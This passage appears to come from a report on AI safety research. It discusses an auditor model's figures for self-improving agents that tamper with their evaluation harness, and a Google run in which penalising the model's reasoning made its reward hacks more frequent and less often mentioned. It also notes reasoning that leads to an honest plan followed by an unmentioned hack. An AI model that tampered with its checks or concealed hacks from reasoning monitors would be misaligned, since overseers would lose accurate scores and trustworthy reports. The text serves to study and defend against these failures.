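| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running versions (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

These rates count every iteration in which Luna flagged at least one edit. The flags are one model's findings, not confirmed cases of tampering. If Luna wrongly flags 6.3% of harmless edits and its errors are independent, an iteration with three harmless edits has a 1 − 0.937³, or about 18%, chance of at least one false alarm. With ten harmless edits, the chance is about 48%. The real chance is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues designed their harmless edits to resemble tampering, and most ordinary edits don't. Luna also missed a quarter of the inserted tampering, so the rates are better for deciding which systems to inspect first than for estimating how often their agents tamper.

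More worryingly, some findings persisted. The final best agents averaged 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, and some of these findings had been present since the first ten iterations of runs of 80 to 100. This would be expected if edits that inflate the score help a version survive selection, although the audit doesn't measure how much any one edit raised a score. Later versions inherit whatever the selected version contains, so checking only the latest edit can miss tampering that entered the harness early. Wang and colleagues recommend continuous audits and evaluation channels that the agent cannot alter.

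### When a penalty makes a warning sign less useful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of tampering. They may be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally done something similar by letting a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning.

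*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

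If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks the model mentioned would fall from 88.8 to about 80, while those it didn't mention would rise from 11.2 to about 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a modest improvement, even though the model was hacking more. The run was small and not part of any production model, so these numbers may not carry over to larger runs.

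This happened because training favoured whatever kept the warning sign from appearing, as it did with the tampering detector in REALab. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may stop being informative even when it is left out of the reward. In some runs by Golechha and colleagues, the model reasoned towards an honest solution and then used a hack it hadn't mentioned. This happened more often when training penalised departures from the original model's behaviour more strongly, even though that penalty didn't target mentions of hacking. A developer who relies on written reasoning should therefore keep comparing it with what the model did, using a sample of cases in which someone has checked the result independently. That sample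 is most useful if its results never enter the model's reward.
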